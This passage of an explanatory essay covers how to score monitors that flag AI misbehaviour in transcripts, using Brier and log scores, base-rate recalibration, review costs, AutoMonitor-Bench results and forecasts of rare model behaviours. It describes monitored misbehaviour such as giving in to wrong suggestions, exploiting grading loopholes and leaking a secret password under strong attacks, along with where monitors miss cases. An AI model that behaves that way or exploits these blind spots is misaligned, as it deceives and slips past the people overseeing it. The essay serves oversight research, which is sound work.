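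After recalibration on this set, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.99 to flagged transcripts and 0.092 to the rest. Its squared errors total about 9 for the flagged group and 91 for the rest, while the baseline's total 2,000 × 0.25 = 500. The Brier skill score is therefore 1 − 100/500 = 0.80, ten times the score on the million transcripts.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Precision | Brier skill | Log-score skill |
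|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.38 |

Each row assumes that the company has recalibrated the monitor for that base rate. If it instead used the test set's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.092 on the million transcripts, the Brier skill score would be about −16. Much of the error would come from the benign transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag, because it would give each of them a 9% chance of being bad.

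Anyone who knows both base rates can correct the probabilities by converting them to odds:

odds in use = odds on the test set × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds on the test set)

A flagged transcript in the test set has odds of 98.8 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 999 in use, so the odds for a flagged transcript in use are 98.8/999 = 0.099, a probability of 0.09.

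This correction works only if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both settings, and the false-alarm rate depends on which benign cases the evaluator chose. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Wang and colleagues built balanced test sets by pairing each X-ray that showed a condition with one that didn't, from patients whose earlier medical notes suggested a similar risk. For collapsed lungs, the model's AUROC fell from 0.879 on the ordinary test set to 0.722 on the matched one. A change in the base rate alone wouldn't have affected AUROC, so the matched images must have been harder to tell apart.

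### Too few bad transcripts

A monitor that assigns every transcript a probability of zero has a total squared error of 1,000 on the million transcripts, so its Brier skill score is 1 − 1,000/999 = −0.001. It nearly matches the baseline but never catches anything. It also classifies 99.9% of transcripts correctly, compared with 99.1% for the monitor that catches 900.

If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. The skill score is then undefined, because it divides by the baseline's error, which is zero. An evaluator could avoid this by using the known base rate of 0.001 as the baseline forecast, but on such a sample a monitor that always outputs zero would get a perfect score of 1.

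Larger samples help mainly because they contain more bad transcripts. In a sample of 10,000, the monitor might catch nine of the ten bad transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 56% to 99.7%, and adding a million benign transcripts wouldn't narrow it. The Brier skill score is also unstable. It would be about 0.04 if the sample contained seven bad transcripts and the monitor caught six, and 0.10 if it contained 13 and the monitor caught 12.

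The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, since 10,000 benign transcripts give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to measure the two rates separately, using ordinary transcripts for false alarms and as many bad ones as possible for recall. Finding missed cases in real use takes a lot of reading, because reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor didn't flag would find one bad transcript on average.

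### Does the Brier score favour forecasts of zero?

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because a forecast of zero can score better than a nonzero forecast, even for an event that sometimes happens. In one of his examples, which Hoessly also discusses, the true probability is 10% and a forecast of 0% beats one of 25%. In another, the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and a forecast of zero beats one of 1 in 400. Jewson considers 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt at forecasting a very small probability and zero a failure.

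His arithmetic is correct. A forecast f adds (f − p)² to the expected Brier score, where p is the true probability, so zero beats any forecast above 2p. But it doesn't follow that the score will encourage forecasts of zero, as he concludes. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 gets the best expected score by forecasting 1 in 1,000. Propriety doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts should rank higher, though, and a user can reasonably prefer a different ranking from the one the Brier score gives.

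The objection matters in practice because forecasters are always somewhat wrong and the Brier score's penalty for stating zero is tiny. When the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the penalty is one millionth, or 0.1% of the baseline's error. A developer who chose between monitors by Brier score could easily pick one that always gives zero probability to a rare kind of misbehaviour.

Jewson recommends the likelihood, which is the probability that the forecasts assigned to all the observed outcomes together. Its logarithm is the sum of the log scores over all cases, with the sign reversed. He writes that a forecast of 25% has a higher likelihood than a forecast of zero in every sample, but this holds only if the event occurs at least once. In a sample without the event, the forecast of zero gets a perfect score under both rules.

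Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, defends the log score on more general grounds. He requires a score to be additive, to be strictly proper, and to depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and he shows that only the log score meets all three requirements. The last requirement rules out the Brier score when there are more than two possible outcomes, because the Brier score then also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. A yes-or-no event has only one other outcome, so the requirement doesn't rule out the Brier score there.

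When a forecast f is close to the true probability p, its error adds (f − p)² to the expected loss under the Brier score and about (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) under the log score. Relative to the Brier score, the log score therefore penalises the same small error about 250 times more heavily at a base rate of 0.1% than at 50%. This is an advantage when the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 matters.

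The log score has the opposite fault. If a monitor assigns zero probability to a single bad transcript, its score is infinitely bad, however well it does on the other 999,999. Jewson thinks this is right because nobody can be completely certain, but a language model that writes "0%" may only be rounding. Evaluators can replace zeros with a small minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum. If the monitor assigns 0.09 to flagged transcripts and zero to the rest, its skill is 0.49 with a minimum of 1 in 10,000 and 0.18 with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. Reporting both scores, along with any minimum used, is worthwhile.

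### Judging a monitor only by incidents

After a serious incident, people ask whether the monitor gave a warning. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on serious incidents rewards alarmism. One of its examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public, and a higher court later acquitted them.

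In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that forecasters can know and a larger random part. A perfect forecaster states the knowable part, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. This is a large bias, because the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always states the mean | 0.99 | 4.30 |
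| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's skill score against the mean is −6.0 over all outcomes. On the largest 5% it is 0.63, higher than the perfect forecaster's 0.51. Extreme outcomes are usually due partly to chance, which the perfect forecaster can't predict. The extremist's bias makes up for this on the extreme outcomes but makes its forecasts worse on all the others.

The effect is even stronger for the monitor in the worked example. On the 1,000 bad transcripts alone, its calibrated probabilities have a Brier score of 0.85, while a monitor that outputs 100% for every transcript has a perfect score of 0. Over the full million transcripts, that second monitor has a skill score of −999.

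This can happen without dishonesty. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecast only on days when it runs out of strawberries. Demand on those days is unusually high, so even a calibrated forecast will seem too low.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score does. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the cost of incidents, evaluators can also use proper scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme values but still score every case. Recall, like any measure based only on bad transcripts, doesn't penalize false alarms. A monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so evaluators need to report its false-alarm rate too.

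### Can a score of 0.08 be good?

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asks how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit comes from differences in skill between players. He assumes major-league batting averages have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Skill then explains 0.025²/(0.27 × 0.73), or about a third of 1%, of the variance in a single attempt. He also asked psychologists at Yale who knew what variance explained means, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

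Abelson explains that skill matters because its effects accumulate. Over 500 attempts, luck mostly averages out, and the same differences in skill would account for about 61% of the variance in players' averages. The epidemiologist James Hanley, in a draft reply published alongside Abelson's paper, argues that single yes-or-no outcomes are so unpredictable that nobody should have expected skill to explain much of their variance.

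The percentage of variance explained is even smaller when events are rare. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a finding by Rosenthal that aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained only 0.11% of the variance.

The monitor in the worked example is useful despite its low score because it concentrates most of the bad transcripts in a group small enough for people to read. But a low score doesn't show that a monitor does this. A second calibrated monitor that flags only 125 of the million transcripts, 100 of them bad, also has a Brier skill score of 0.08, yet it misses most of the bad transcripts.

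| | Monitor flagging 10,000 | Monitor flagging 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier skill | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Log-score skill | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.91% | 0.0025% |
| Precision | 9% | 80% |
| Total cost if a review costs $5 | $150,000 | $900,625 |
| Total cost if a review costs $100 | $1,100,000 | $912,500 |

The last two rows assume that each unreviewed bad transcript costs the company $1,000 and that a review always prevents this loss. Without a monitor, the total would be $1 million. If each review costs $5, the monitor that flags 10,000 transcripts is much better. If each costs $100, it is worse than having no monitor.

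### What to report beside the score

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second monitor might catch many more bad transcripts if it also flagged 10,000. Evaluators can compare monitors fairly by reporting recall at the same false-alarm rate, which should reflect how many transcripts people can review. Wang and colleagues use 5%, which is far too high for this company because it would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught every bad transcript, its precision would be only about 2%.

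The evaluator also has to say how the threshold was set. When Wang and colleagues gave each risk group its own threshold, their model was generally less sensitive for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones. With a single threshold, the pattern reversed. The model gave high-risk patients higher scores overall, so it was more sensitive for them and also raised more false alarms among them. Similarly, a monitor with one threshold might flag a large share of security-related transcripts and hardly any others. The threshold should be set on separate data, like any other fitted part of a monitor.

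Precision is only meaningful at the base rate the monitor will face in use. If r is recall, a is the false-alarm rate and p is the real base rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p))

If nobody knows the base rate, the evaluator can report precision at several plausible values.

Expected cost combines all of these. If a review costs c and each missed case costs L, then for N transcripts

expected cost = c × (number flagged) + L × (1 − r)pN

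Using the worked monitor costs less than doing nothing when 900L is greater than 10,000c, which means L must be more than about 11 times c. That ratio is one divided by the monitor's precision. Reviewing every transcript costs even less when L is more than 9,900 times c, so for a catastrophic kind of misbehaviour, a monitor with 90% recall may not be good enough to replace full review.

The general skill formula also works with these costs. At $5 per review, a perfect monitor would cost $5,000, so the monitor in the worked example has a skill of (1,000,000 − 150,000)/(1,000,000 − 5,000) = 0.85 against doing nothing. Its Brier skill score is 0.08.

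The forecast-verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when a miss has serious consequences, but that squared-error scores penalize such forecasts heavily. A monitor doesn't need to over-forecast, because it can report its actual estimate, such as 9%, and the company can review everything above 1%. The probabilities then remain usable if the cost of a review changes.

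### What AutoMonitor-Bench measures

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source. Exactly half of the benchmark's 3,010 samples contain misbehaviour, because each bad response is paired with a benign response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes unsafe answers, insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in the grading.

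Miss rates (one minus recall) ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. Monitors with lower miss rates usually had higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). The table gives both rates for four monitors whose only task was to detect whether misbehaviour occurred. The last three columns are calculated from these rates.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Brier skill, yes/no as 1/0 | Brier skill, recalibrated | Precision if 0.1% are bad |
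|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.38 | 0.10 | 0.18% |

On a test set where half the responses are bad, a yes-or-no monitor's Brier skill score is 1 − 2 × (miss rate + false-alarm rate), so it needs more than 75% accuracy to score above zero. None of these four monitors is that accurate. The recalibrated scores show that they can still distinguish bad responses from benign ones to some extent.

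At the worked example's base rate, the monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 850 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but also about 360,000 benign ones. Its recalibrated Brier skill score would fall from 0.25 to 0.001. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. The benchmark's benign responses often come from harmful requests or from prompts designed to elicit misbehavior, and most real transcripts would look less suspicious. The monitors were also mostly chosen for their low cost, and much stronger models have since appeared.

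Yang and colleagues also asked the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the miss rate from 0.15 to 0.07 but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.36 to 0.58. The monitor's recalibrated skill on the benchmark falls from 0.25 to 0.17. At a base rate of 0.1%, each additional catch would require about 2,750 more reviews, which could be worthwhile only if the misbehaviour were very harmful.

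A monitor's recall also depends on what kinds of misbehaviour the test includes. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 0.59 to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03, but its miss rate rose to 0.86 on coding tasks where the misbehaviour was exploiting loopholes.

### When nobody has seen the event

If testing has produced no cases of some misbehaviour, developers can't measure a monitor's recall on real examples of it, but they can still try to estimate how likely the AI system is to misbehave when many more people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it will show the behaviour. This probability can be one in a million, so a query may still produce the behaviour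 even if its first hundred replies are harmless.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, from repeated replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p to −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
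4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 4.1 at one query in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about e⁻⁴·¹, or 1.7%.

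Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

These forecasts can have skill scores too, because evaluators can measure the elicitation probability even if the behaviour never occurs. The paper's baseline assumes that −ln p follows a lognormal distribution across all queries. For misuse, the average error in predicting the highest probability was 1.7 powers of ten, against 2.4 for the baseline, which gives a skill score of 0.29. For predicting how many queries would exceed a given risk, the error with 1,000 test queries was 0.76, against 4.04 for the baseline, which gives a skill score of 0.81. Much of that second score comes from the baseline's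 poor fit to the riskiest queries. The baseline's error was even larger with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

The method assumes that the riskiest test queries resemble the riskiest ones in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that it can badly underestimate the risk when a rare, dangerous kind of input is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the common inputs. In one of their experiments, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

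They built that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 language models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

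Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the AI system itself so that its risks follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training data included the strong attacks, so the method can't be expected to help with a kind of input that nobody has thought to include.

An evaluator can at least put an upper bound on how common such an input is. If it doesn't appear in n randomly chosen queries, a 95% upper bound on its share of all queries is about 3/n. After 1,000 queries without one, such inputs could still make up 0.3% of all queries, or three million in a billion. The bound also doesn't show how the system would respond to them.
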